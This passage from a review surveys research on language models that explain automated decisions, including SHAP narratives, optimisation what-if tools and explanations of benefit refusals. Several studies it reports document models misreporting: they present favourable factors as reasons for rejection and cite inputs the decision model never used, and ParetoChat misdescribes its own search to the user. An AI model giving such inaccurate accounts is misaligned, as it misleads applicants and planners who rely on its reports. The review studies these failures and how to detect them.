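Most of the language models in these experiments date from 2023 or 2024, and their error rates are now mainly of historical interest. Newer studies have tested more recent models, but on SHAP values rather than counterfactual changes. Both tasks require a language model to report input values correctly, but a SHAP explanation also has to state whether each input counted for or against the result and which inputs mattered most.

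This later work takes its checking method from *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024). A second language model reads the finished explanation and extracts the rank, direction and value it gives for each input. An ordinary program then compares these with the true figures. This is better than checking a separate form because it tests the text people will read.

The method also seems reliable. When the researchers scrambled the SHAP values before generating the explanations, the check flagged every resulting text. In another test, it flagged eight of 60 explanations for errors in rank or direction, and only one of those was a false alarm.

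He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, used the check to correct explanations as well as grade them. A language model receives a list of the inputs it got wrong, rewrites the text, and submits it again. They tried this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other models, on 100 cases from five datasets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of explanations with at least one error fell from 30 to 3.

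That figure needs qualifying because the starting texts came from the worst of four runs by an older DeepSeek model, chosen to leave room for improvement. The same check also guided the revisions and counted the remaining errors, so any mistake it consistently missed would have stayed in the text uncounted. Even so, the study shows that most misreporting can be corrected when the true values are available. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, simple feedback naming the faulty input worked better than detailed instructions for fixing it. When He and Martens added another component to make the text flow better, the order of importance became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

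*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) shows more directly how often current systems make these mistakes. The study used five language models to explain unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission, with 100 cases from each of four datasets.

| Language model | Correct values | Correct direction of influence |
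|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% |

The values were mostly right, even from the cheapest models. Errors of direction were more common, and 86% of them presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the rejection. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors "plausible falsehoods". In the promotion data, for example, having one to five years of experience always helped the employee. In 37 of 39 cases, GPT-4o mini's explanation described it as a disadvantage, replacing the computed result with the common-sense idea that more experience goes with stability and commitment.

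Requiring language models to give a reason can itself cause misreporting. The researchers assigned students to remedial classes if the decision model gave them more than a 10% chance of failing. As a result, a third of the students in the sample were assigned to these classes even though the three most influential inputs all pointed towards passing. A truthful explanation would probably have had to mention the low threshold. Instead, two of the language models presented strengths as weaknesses, describing students who had never failed a class as having faced challenges in the past. In the promotion data, GPT-4o mini sometimes wrongly described employees who had outside job offers as having few.

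GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important input right for only 37% of women, against 70% of men. It made these mistakes more often for people with one to five years of experience, and more women than men were in that range. Withholding people's sex from the language model would not solve this, because the error depends on their experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences in accuracy between groups.

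Some unsupported reasons can also be easy to detect. The decision model for students never used their health, and the prompt made this clear. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 28% of its explanations for students in poor health, and in nearly half of those it claimed that health affected the result. A program with a list of the decision model's inputs could flag such claims.

The check can verify that a reason cites a real input and gets its direction right, but it cannot test any further explanation. If a language model writes that a long loan counted against an applicant because long loans give more time for things to go wrong, the check can confirm only that the loan's length counted against the applicant. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to score such additions by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Perplexity did not work well on full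 paragraphs, and He and Martens had no more success with it. Even a better version would measure only plausibility, so a false but predictable reason could still score well.

None of these systems reruns the decision model to check its stated reasons before showing an explanation, although tools that answer what-if questions about optimisers already rerun the model for each question.

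## Systems that answer what-if questions by running a model

Business planners often want to know the effect of a change, such as the cost of closing a warehouse for a week. The decision model is usually an optimiser, a program that looks for the cheapest or most profitable plan that satisfies a list of requirements, called constraints. Answering a new question means changing the model's mathematics, which most planners can't do, so they have to wait for an engineer.

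A language model can turn a user's what-if question into a small change to the mathematical model. A solver (the software that finds the best plan) then computes a new plan, and the language model puts the result into a sentence. The figures in the answer come from the solver, so the language model doesn't have to calculate or guess them.

### One question through OptiGuide

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) introduces OptiGuide, a system of this kind deployed in the supply chain of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) explains the design with a generic network of factories and retailers. One sample question is how much more the plan would cost if retailer R could use products only from factory F.

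The question is theirs, but the figures here are an invention. Factories F and G can each make 100 units, and retailers R and S each need 80. Shipping one unit costs:

| | To retailer R | To retailer S |
|---|---|---|
| From factory F | $5 | $4 |
| From factory G | $3 | $6 |

Write x_FR for the number of units that go from F to R, and so on. The solver has to

minimise 5x_FR + 3x_GR + 4x_FS + 6x_GS

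while giving each retailer 80 units and taking no more than 100 from either factory. The cheapest plan supplies R from G and S from F, and costs $560. The planner's question then goes through four steps.

1. OptiGuide adds some stored examples to the question, each pairing an earlier question with the code that answers it.
2. The language model writes code that adds one constraint, x_GR = 0, so that G can send nothing to R.
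3. The solver runs again. F now sends 80 units to R and its remaining 20 to S, and G sends the other 60 to S. This plan costs $840.
4. The language model reports that the restriction would add $280.

The planner uses the new plan only for comparison, and the existing one stays in force. The language model can write the code without access to the company's data.

Moving R's 80 units from a $3 route to a $5 route accounts for $160 of the increase. The rest arises because F runs out of capacity and S has to get 60 units by a more expensive route. The solver includes this extra cost because the capacity limit is one of its constraints, but someone who looked only at the shipping prices could easily miss it.

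At Microsoft, planners use the tool to ask questions about the plan that assigns servers to data centres, such as how much costs would rise if a group of servers arrived a week earlier. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that the deployed version uses GPT-4, is right about 90% of the time, and answers in minutes instead of days. They estimate that it has cut the time planners spend investigating these plans by about 23%. Microsoft's *OptiGuide* project page also reports that the tool is used in production.

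These are the company's own figures, and the chapter doesn't explain how anyone estimated the saving. It also claims that the faster answers have not reduced accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with one wrong answer in ten unless the engineers were wrong about as often. Microsoft limits the risk by supporting only the most common what-if questions and showing planners which kinds the tool can handle.

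### Five kinds of question

Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025) built OptiChat, a similar system for optimisation models in general. They collected questions from practitioners and sorted them into five kinds.

| Kind | Example | How OptiChat finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing | No plan is possible. How much more capacity do we need? | Finds the smallest total adjustment that makes a plan possible |
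| Retrieval | Which aircraft should fly this route? | Looks up the value in the solved model |
| Sensitivity | How will fluctuations in orders affect profit? | Reads off how fast the best result changes near the current values |
| What-if | Can we still meet demand if the emissions limit falls by 10%? | Changes the number and solves again |
| Why-not | Why not build a boiler or a furnace? | Adds a constraint that forces the alternative and solves again |

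Answering a diagnosing question requires searching for the smallest change, as in the loan example, and the answer again depends on how the search weights different adjustments. Chen and colleagues mention that the weights could represent the cost of each adjustment.

Sensitivity and what-if questions can sound alike, but they need different calculations. In the invented network, each extra unit that R orders costs $3 because G has spare capacity, but this rate holds for only 20 units. If R ordered 30 more, multiplying by the rate would give $90, but solving the model again gives $110 because the last ten units would have to come from F at $5 each. This kind of rate is also unavailable when a model contains whole-number or yes-or-no decisions, so OptiChat suggests that the user name a specific change, which turns the question into a what-if question.

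What-if and why-not questions both require solving the model again, but they change different parts of it. A what-if question changes a number already in the model, such as an emissions limit. Chen and colleagues could therefore write one function in advance for all such questions, and the language model only has to supply the number's name and new value.

A why-not question challenges the recommended plan itself. There is no existing number to change for "build a boiler or a furnace", because the solver decides whether to build them. The language model therefore has to write a new constraint requiring at least one boiler or furnace. In Chen and colleagues' illustration, forcing that choice raises the cost from $0.673 million to $1.329 million. Users can propose any combination of decisions, so no set of functions written in advance could cover them all.

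A question's wording doesn't always show which kind it is. The question about retailer R is worded like a what-if question, but it restricts the plan's decisions and needs a new constraint.

### How often the translation is right

To test OptiChat, Chen and colleagues recruited 29 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers with experience in optimisation. The recruits wrote 172 question-and-answer pairs about 24 models, from supply chains to oil refining, and several of the paper's authors checked each pair.

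For the first four kinds of question, an answer counted as correct if the language model chose the right function and gave it the right inputs. For why-not questions, a second language model compared the new best result with the known one. The researchers then reviewed the matches by hand, because a wrong constraint can occasionally produce the right total.

This can happen in the invented network. Suppose the language model misreads the planner's question and writes x_FS = 0, so that F may supply only R. G must then send 80 units to S, which leaves it 20 for R, and F supplies R's other 60. This plan also costs $840, but R still receives 20 units from G, the factory the planner wanted to exclude.

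The table gives the percentage of correct answers with four language models from OpenAI.

| Kind of question | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing | 53.8 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| Retrieval | 66.7 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Sensitivity | 72.2 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| What-if | 64.1 | 94.9 | 84.6 | 87.2 |
| Why-not | 62.2 | 54.1 | 62.2 | 78.4 |
| All | 62.8 | 83.1 | 84.3 | 88.9 |

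All four models are now old, so the rates matter less than the pattern, which is that why-not questions were the hardest for every model except the smallest. Small differences mean little, because the percentages are consistent with a set of only 37 why-not questions, and o3's lead over GPT-4.1 on these comes to six answers.

Chen and colleagues also removed the ready-made functions and had the language models write code for everything. GPT-4.1 then got every diagnosing and sensitivity question wrong, because these need specialist techniques. But its accuracy on what-if questions fell only to 82.1%, and o3's rose to 92.3%. Both models could write code that changes a number, but they failed more often when they had to express somebody's alternative plan as a constraint. This suggests that the need to write code does not explain those failures.

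Nearly half of GPT-4.1's errors were syntax errors, such as code that would not run, compared with 10% for o3, the better model. Another 65% of o3's errors were logic errors, in which the system solves the wrong problem without warning. If these shares apply to the same 172 questions, o3 made logic errors on about 7% of them and GPT-4.1 on about 3%. A user is more likely to act on a wrong answer than on an error message.

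The scores measure whether the system computed the right thing, but they don't cover the sentence the user reads. However, Chen and colleagues observed no misreporting when the language model had chosen the right function and inputs.

### Turning preferences into numbers

Planners often have conflicting goals, such as low cost and fast delivery. Ceyhan (2026) built *ParetoChat* for such cases at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway.com. The user describes a good compromise in ordinary language, and a language model turns this into settings for the solver. ParetoChat then presents the result, explains which settings it used, and prompts the user for a reaction.

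Ceyhan demonstrates ParetoChat on a short list of delivery options. The user first asks for a solution that balances cost and time equally. ParetoChat gives each goal a weight of 50%, and the solver selects an option that costs €9,000 and takes 36 minutes. When the user asks for an option that takes around 30 minutes, ParetoChat sets a target and finds one that costs €25,000 and takes 34 minutes. The user objects to the price and asks for something in between. ParetoChat restricts the search to the range between the two options and finds one that costs €14,000 and takes 35 minutes.

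Weighting the two goals "equally" involves an unstated choice of how to measure them. The solver puts each goal on a scale from the best to the worst value on the list, which runs from €5,000 to €101,000 for cost and from 30 to 50 minutes for time. Equal weights on those scales make one minute worth €4,800. That rate depends on the most extreme options on the list, and the reply to the user doesn't include it.

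The reply to the second request has a different fault. ParetoChat wrote that it had looked for a time "as close as possible to your target of 30 minutes", but the list included an option at exactly 30 minutes, for €100,000. Ceyhan explains that the system avoided this extreme because the user had earlier asked for balance. The user probably wanted that, but the reply misdescribes the search and could lead the user to believe that no faster delivery was possible.

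ParetoChat doesn't let users add their own constraints, so it could not handle the question about retailer R. This restriction leaves fewer ways to mistranslate a request, but Ceyhan still found translation errors when applying the system to past courier assignments. He concludes that users should be able to see and correct the settings.

In the main experiment, a language model acted as the decision maker, and a hidden formula scored each solution it received. ParetoChat needed to generate fewer solutions than two established methods did, but the quality of its solutions was less consistent. Human planners might get worse results, because they may word their requests less clearly than a language model does.

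### Simulated health advice

Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, divided the work similarly to advise people on their habits. They replaced the solver with SensorWM, a forecasting model trained on weekly records from 96,957 users of Fitbit activity trackers. It takes a person's recent measurements, such as heart rate and breathing rate, and a schedule of daily steps, sleep and cardio exercise. It predicts the person's measurements week by week under that schedule.

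A formula converts the predictions into a "health age". This is the person's real age, adjusted up or down according to published associations between disease and four measurements: resting heart rate, steps, sleep and active minutes. For each candidate set of habits, the program simulates 12 weeks and compares the final health age with the one predicted if nothing changes. It ranks the candidates by

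score = reduction in health age / (1 + effort)

To calculate effort, it divides each change by how much that habit normally varies for the person, squares the results and adds them up. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone's steps typically vary by 1,000 a day and their sleep by 30 minutes. Adding 1,000 steps has an effort of 1, and adding 30 minutes of sleep as well brings it to 2. If the first plan lowers the predicted health age by 1.2 years and the second by 1.5, their scores are 0.6 and 0.5, so the easier plan ranks higher.

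This improves on measuring everyone's effort by the same scale. But a record of past habits doesn't show why those habits vary, and the coaches who reviewed the plans pointed out that it leaves out work schedules and caring duties.

The program passes up to three options to a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which writes a coaching plan. The plan may recommend only steps, sleep and exercise. It may not tell anyone to lower their resting heart rate, which the researchers treat as a result of behaviour rather than something a person can change directly.

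Lee and colleagues compared these plans with others that the same language model wrote from the same personal records, but without health ages or simulations. Five lifestyle coaches and five clinicians each reviewed pairs of plans for 49 people. The coaches preferred the simulation-based plan in 71.4% of comparisons and expected people to follow it better in 71.0%. Clinicians judged the exercise intensity safe in 99.2% of ratings for the simulation-based plans and 97.6% for the others, but the difference was not significant.

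The coaches preferred these plans mainly because they contrasted the benefits of changing with the results of carrying on as before. They found this contrast in 73.5% of the simulation-based plans and 5.7% of the others. This difference is unsurprising, because only one version of the language model had received a forecast of both futures. The experts could judge how well a plan used a forecast, but not whether the forecast was right. Some clinicians thought the forecasts were too optimistic for certain high-risk people, whose predicted health age fell by four or five years in 12 weeks.

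Nobody followed any of the plans, so the study can't show an effect on health, and the forecasts don't establish one either. SensorWM predicted resting heart rate well, with an R-squared of 0.877, meaning that its predictions accounted for 87.7% of the variation. But the researchers gave it the habits that people had actually recorded, so the test doesn't show how well it predicts what happens when someone deliberately adopts different habits. For example, a person who has recovered from an illness may walk more and have a lower heart rate in the same week, and a model trained on such records could wrongly attribute the lower heart rate to the walking.

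Habits very different from a person's past behaviour add another difficulty. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026) caution in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* that the results of learned models can quickly worsen far from their training data, especially without guidance such as a causal framework.

Part of the predicted benefit also follows by definition, because the health age is calculated partly from steps and sleep. Under the published formula, going from 5,000 to 9,000 steps a day lowers the health age by about 2.4 years even if nothing else about the person changes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their projections are associations, not established causal effects, and call for randomised trials.

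### When the language model predicts the outcome itself

In a simpler design, the user describes the situation and the proposed change, and the language model itself predicts what would happen, with no solver or simulator involved. Yang (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 this way to try to estimate how loans from LendingClub, an online lending platform, would each have turned out at a different interest rate.

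Nobody can observe those outcomes, so Yang first tested how well GPT-3.5 predicted the lender's return at the rates borrowers actually paid. The test used 10,000 loans and increasingly elaborate prompts.

| Prompt | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Loan and borrower details, answering as the borrower | 1.97% |
| The same details, answering as a credit expert | 1.97% |
| With average figures for the platform | 1.96% |
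| With a machine-learning prediction as well | 2.31% |
| With an instruction to reason step by step | 2.76% |
| With a simulated discussion among four experts | 2.84% |
| Gradient boosting, without a language model | 3.48% |

Yang describes GPT-3.5's best result as comparable to that of gradient boosting, a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. But all of these figures are very low, and GPT-3.5 made no progress until the prompt included another model's prediction. Its raw predictions were also worse than guessing the average return. Yang statistically corrected both these and the machine-learning predictions before calculating R-squared. The corrected figure measures how closely predictions rise and fall with the real returns, even if the raw predictions are far too high or too low.

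When Yang combined GPT-3.5's best predictions with those of gradient boosting, GPT-3.5's predictions received a weight of about 5%, a small but statistically significant contribution.

Yang then asked how long repayment would have taken at other interest rates. One borrower had repaid a loan in 36 months at 14.99%. For a rate of 13.08%, a survival model, which estimates the time until an event such as repayment, predicted repayment in 8 months. GPT-3.5 received that prediction along with the other details, simulated a discussion among four experts, and answered 22 months.

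In the discussion, the first expert finds 8 months a bit optimistic and suggests 12 to 15. The others point to the borrower's heavy use of existing credit and push the estimate later. Yang regards this coherent reasoning as one sign that language models suit the task.

But coherence can't show which prediction is right, because there is a sensible case for either. A lower rate makes early repayment easier, and heavy debts make it harder. The reasoning includes both effects but doesn't estimate their size. There is also a simpler explanation for the answer of 22, which is halfway between two figures in the prompt, 36 and 8. This may be a coincidence, but averaging them would give the same answer without any reasoning about credit. One way to test this would be to change the 8 to 20 and see whether the answer moves towards 28.

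Yang checked the answers against two rules. A borrower who repaid in full should still do so at a lower rate, and one who defaulted should still default at a higher rate. GPT-3.5's answers satisfied the first rule in 99.6% of cases and the second in 85.3%. Answers from the newer GPT-4o were more consistent, satisfying both rules for every loan in a sample of 10,000. However, the rules exclude very little, since answers of 8 months and 22 months would both satisfy them.

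Across all the loans, GPT-3.5 predicted that 9.65% of borrowers would default at the new rates, while the survival model predicted 6.22%. The actual share at the old rates was 12.34%, and Yang takes GPT-3.5's closer figure as a sign that it can correct the survival model's mistakes. But GPT-3.5 had been given each loan's actual outcome, so it could easily stay close to the old result. A proper test would need a lender to randomly assign different rates to similar borrowers and compare each method's predictions with what those groups then repaid.

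The survival model's estimate of 8 months could be just as wrong, since running the model shows only what it predicts. Its advantage is that people can inspect its assumptions and the same inputs give the same answer. Yang notes that GPT-3.5 can answer the same prompt differently each time.

### What running the model leaves open

Running the model makes the arithmetic dependable, which is an advantage over asking a language model to estimate the cost. With x_GR = 0, the cheapest plan in the invented network costs $840, and anyone with the same model and a reliable solver can confirm it.

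The solver can't determine whether x_GR = 0 was the right constraint, because that depends on what the user's question meant. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example of a planner who asks whether the company can "utilize factory F better". That could mean lower costs, higher output or steadier output, and each would lead to a different plan. They suggest training users to ask more precise questions or having the system ask for clarification. Ceyhan describes OR-Clarify, a 2026 benchmark by Ge and colleagues that examines which questions a system asks and whether it silently assumes unstated business rules.

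An easier safeguard is to show the constraint in plain words beside the answer. A planner who reads "Factory F sends nothing to retailer S" will notice the mistake, which is not apparent from the plausible total of $840.

The answer also depends on the model's assumptions. The invented network assumes that shipping prices stay the same however much the company ships, which a real carrier might not accept. OptiGuide limits this risk by making small changes to a model that specialists have already built. Simchi-Levi and colleagues are much more cautious about having a language model write the whole model, because they lack the tools to check the result. Feldkamp and colleagues add that, for some kinds of simulation, several different models can be valid translations of the same description; a solver would run any of them without reporting an error.

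Comparing the forced plan with the original one gives only the extra cost of the alternative, although Chen and colleagues suggest that it also shows which constraints ruled the alternative out. Explaining the extra cost requires further runs of the model. If a language model explained the extra $280 by saying that F is a more expensive source for R, the planner could check by removing F's capacity limit and solving again. The cost would fall from $840 to $720, so the higher cost of supplying R from F accounts for $160 of the increase and F's limited capacity for the other $120. A planner who accepted the language model's explanation would have no reason to consider expanding factory F.

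## Tests against an exact decision rule

A true but incomplete reason, like the one about factory F's prices, can do more harm in a refusal letter, because the applicant may spend months fixing only the problem the letter mentions.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example based on US public housing rules. A family has net assets above $100,000 and owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars it from public housing. Gemma-4-12B, a small open language model, received the rules and the application and explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit, citing the correct regulation. The explanation is true, but if the family brought its assets below $100,000 and applied again, the agency would refuse it again because of the home.

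This explanation would pass the automatic checks that He and Martens used because it names a real input and states its value and direction correctly.

### When an explanation gives recourse

Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites, and to nothing else on the application, would reverse the decision. Changing what the applicant requests doesn't count, so a student who wanted a Pell grant (a federal grant for undergraduates) has not obtained recourse by applying for a loan instead.

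"Reason" has a stricter definition here than in ordinary speech. A set of facts on an application is sufficient for a refusal if every application that shares those facts fails under the rules, whatever its other entries. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one fact is removed, because some application that shares the remaining facts would succeed. The family in the example has two sufficient reasons for refusal, its assets and its home, each of which is a single fact.

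Some reasons contain several facts. Under SNAP, the US food assistance programme, one ground for refusal is that a person studies at least half-time in higher education and meets none of the student exemptions. Neither fact is enough without the other, so changing either one removes this ground for refusal.

An explanation gives recourse exactly when the changeable facts it cites include at least one from every sufficient reason. If C is the set of changeable facts that the explanation cites, the condition is

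C ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every sufficient reason R.

"Changeable" here covers everything except the facts that describe the request. Those stay fixed, so they drop out of the reasons before the comparison. (If the request alone is enough for a refusal, no explanation can help and the property is undefined.)

The condition is necessary because each reason is enough for a refusal on its own. If an explanation cites no fact from one of the reasons, changing the cited facts leaves every fact in that reason as it was, so the applicant is still refused.

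If an explanation cites a fact from every sufficient reason for a refusal, then some change to the cited facts must also bring approval. Suppose no such change would. The uncited facts would then be sufficient for a refusal, and discarding the unnecessary ones, one at a time, would leave a sufficient reason made up entirely of uncited facts. This contradicts the assumption that the explanation cites a fact from every sufficient reason.

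In the housing case, an explanation that cites only the assets or only the home misses one of the two reasons, while one that cites both succeeds. Even then, the family could run into the side effects that Karimi and colleagues describe. If the family sells the home, the proceeds may push its assets back over the limit, and Arunkumar's encoding of the rules does not link the two facts.

Under the invented loan rule, by contrast, a large enough change to the applicant's income, debt or length of employment would bring approval on its own. The refusal therefore has one sufficient reason, which contains all three facts, and an explanation that cites any of them gives the applicant recourse. The failure in the housing case arises when a rule contains separate grounds for refusal that nothing else on the application can offset.

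This result restates a known link between the reasons for a decision and the changes that would reverse it when the request is held fixed, and Arunkumar doesn't claim it as new. It is useful for prediction. An explanation that gives just one complete reason works only if that reason shares a fact with every other reason, and anyone who has the rules can check this before a language model writes the explanation.

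### How often one reason is enough

Arunkumar turned seven sets of published rules into small programs. Two are sample policies for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may use a document or a code repository. Two come from Gatekeeper, a tool that accepts or rejects software that people want to run on a shared computing cluster. The other three cover SNAP for people living alone, federal student aid, and admission to public housing. Each program has five to ten inputs, each with few possible values, so Arunkumar could run it on every combination.

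| Rule system | Possible refusals | With two or more reasons | Of those, share where no single reason is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, documents | 4,504 | 1,900 | 95% |
| Cedar, GitHub | 336 | 16 | 0% |
| Gatekeeper, software sources | 448 | 192 | 100% |
| Gatekeeper, privileged programs | 276 | 56 | 100% |
| SNAP | 3,108 | 2,176 | 95% |
| Student aid | 3,428 | 3,246 | 99.8% |
| Public housing | 2,292 | 2,204 | 100% |

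The GitHub policy is the exception because its reasons share a fact about the person's role, and changing that fact removes them all. The rule on privileged programs shows why the request has to stay fixed. It rejects new deployments but exempts updates, so every reason for a refusal includes the fact that the request is not an update. Submitting an update would remove all of these reasons at once, but it would be a different request.

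These shares are based on counting every possible combination of facts once, so they are not rates among real applicants. Only 12 of the 2,304 combinations in the housing program qualify. Real applicants may well have fewer obstacles at a time, but nobody has measured how many actual refusals have several independent grounds.

The rules also depend on facts that a person cannot reasonably be told to change, such as citizenship or lifetime registration as a sex offender. Such facts, together with the request, rule out approval in 45% of the SNAP refusals with several reasons, 70% of those for student aid and 86% of those for housing. These applicants should honestly be told that nothing would help, but the study did not measure whether language models tell them.

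### What the language models wrote

For each rule system, Arunkumar drew 30 refusals with one reason and 30 with several, for a total of 420 cases. With the request held fixed, 186 of the 210 several-reason cases still have at least two reasons. Twenty language models explained the refusals five times for each prompt, but the larger models explained only the several-reason cases. The prompt contained the request, the decision, the rules and a sentence on how the rules combine, and the standard version asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. The main prompts produced 141,750 explanations in total.

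Another language model, Qwen3-14B, listed the facts each explanation gave as reasons, and an ordinary program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the rule system's decision. In other tests, such as those in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), language models suggest changes that would alter their own decisions.

The table gives the share of explanations with recourse validity in the several-reason cases, from the worst model in each group to the best.

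| Language models | Short note for the log | Short note naming every rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 open models, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% | 55–91% |
| 4 open models, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% | 84–98% |
| 5 models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 92–99% | 96–99% |

Among the 15 models with a published score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability, more capable models gave recourse more often (a rank correlation of 0.88). Models with similar scores could still differ widely: Gemma-4-31B gave recourse 97% of the time, while Qwen3-32B, which scored a few points lower on the index, did so only 54% of the time.

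Whether a model reasons before answering accounts for much of this variation. When Arunkumar ran four of the open models with more reasoning, their rates rose from 40–77% to 89–99%. The explanations cited less than one extra fact on average, so the improvement came mostly from citing better facts. Arunkumar did not read the reasoning and can't say what changed.

Every group did worse as the number of reasons grew.

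| Sufficient reasons | Small open models | Small open models naming every rule | Open models with more reasoning | Anthropic and OpenAI models | Facts in the smallest working change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

The bottom row covers only 34 cases. In these hardest cases, a note has to mention four or five separate facts in at most four sentences. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned about that many on average, so the limit doesn't make success impossible. With a higher reasoning setting on these cases, Sonnet rose from 76% to 93% and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 76% to 78%.

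Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% on public housing, when it wasn't given the rules. The same condition would apply if an organisation asked a language model to explain decisions from a system whose rules the model can't access.

Arunkumar separately tested which reasons five open models leave out when they explain refusals by an invented gateway, which decides whether an AI agent may use a tool. Arunkumar told the models that the order of the rules had no meaning. When two models each gave a single reason for the same refusal, they chose the same one 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 37% to 48% expected by chance. They most often chose the rule against writing to unknown internet domains, followed, for two of the models, by the rule against interns exporting financial data in bulk. Both rules remained the most common choices when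 Arunkumar moved them to the middle of the list. If models show similar preferences among benefit rules, a refused applicant who asks another language model may well get the same reason and take it for confirmation.

### Why checks for correct reasons miss the failure

Organisations that test explanations usually ask whether the stated reasons are correct. Arunkumar tried three automatic measures of this: whether the explanation gives a reason that the rule system recorded, whether it covers any one reason completely, and how many of the cited facts belong to some reason.

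Arunkumar used AUROC to measure how well each check identifies explanations with recourse validity. AUROC is the probability that a check gives a randomly chosen explanation with recourse validity a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, counting ties as half. A perfect check has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

The check against recorded reasons scored 0.93 when small open models explained refusals that had a single reason. It scored 0.49 on refusals with several reasons, both for the small models and when Arunkumar included all 20 models. The other two checks scored 0.48. The result for the GitHub policy, whose reasons share a fact, again matched the theory's prediction. For the small models, the check against recorded reasons scored 0.78 on that policy and 0.50 to 0.57 on the other six systems.

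When an application was refused for several reasons, Gemma-3-12B gave a recorded reason in 88% of its explanations, but only 23% offered recourse, meaning that an applicant who followed the advice would be approved. Gemma-4-31B gave a recorded reason in 80% of its explanations and offered recourse in 97%. Gemma-3-12B therefore ranks higher by the usual standard, which is whether an explanation gives a recorded reason, even though its advice is much less likely to get the applicant approved. Across the 17,859 explanations that covered at least one reason completely, applicants who followed the advice would still be refused in 37% of cases.

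The number of reasons covered was more informative. Explanations that fully covered one reason gave recourse about as often as those that covered none (49% against 48%), but those that covered two or more gave recourse 75% of the time. This difference is partly true by definition, since covering every reason guarantees recourse.

The small models also chose their facts inefficiently. All 11 gave recourse less often than they would have by picking the same number of facts at random from those that belonged to some reason. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 26 percentage points. Presumably the models tended to give every fact in one reason, when one fact from each reason would have been more useful.

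A check against the law has the same weakness. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, used 50 appeal cases from CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. A language model translated the regulations and each agency's explanation into logic, and a solver tested whether the explanation could justify the decision. In one case, a county had ended a San Diego resident's benefits because their monthly income of $2,678.41 exceeded the $2,082 limit, and the solver accepted the explanation. To create explanations that ought to fail, the researchers reversed each decision and kept the stated reason. The solver was right about 98% of the time.

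This test at least used reasons that agencies had given to real people. But the reversed cases are easy, because a high income plainly doesn't justify an approval. The researchers also used only decisions that rested on a single provision. The housing explanation would pass this test, because excess assets justify a refusal.

Testing the cited facts one at a time can produce the opposite error. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) tests, among other things, whether the factors a language model names are necessary for its own decision, meaning that changing one would change the output. In the housing case, neither the assets nor the home is necessary, so a test of necessity alone would reject both true reasons.

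### Asking a language model to judge

Many developers use one language model to grade another's answers. Arunkumar gave three such judges the application, the rules, the decision and an explanation, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 whether the reasons were true, whether changing exactly the named facts would lead to approval, and how good the explanation was overall. The table shows how well each rating identified explanations with recourse validity, again measured by AUROC.

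| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would acting on them work? | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 for truth. That rating was barely related to whether an explanation gave a recorded reason. Asking about the outcome worked much better, at least for two of the judges. The high scores for overall quality are partly due to the order of the questions, since each judge had just considered whether the advice would work. When Arunkumar put the questions to GPT-6 Luna separately, its score on quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while its score on the outcome held up.

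A benefits agency could easily adopt this by changing the question it asks its judge. It would still need a set of cases with exact answers to find out whether its judge resembles GPT-6 Luna or Qwen3.8-27B. The judges in the experiment were also given the full rules, so the results don't show how they would do with a decision model whose workings nobody has written down.

In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that judges do badly on a related task. They had six language models decide cases under written rules and justify the decisions, with cases covering policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transfers. In their opening example, two answers correctly reject a claim. The first rejects it because the claimant missed a deadline, overlooking a valid waiver. The second accounts for the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover it. A claimant who received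 the first answer would waste an appeal on proving the waiver.

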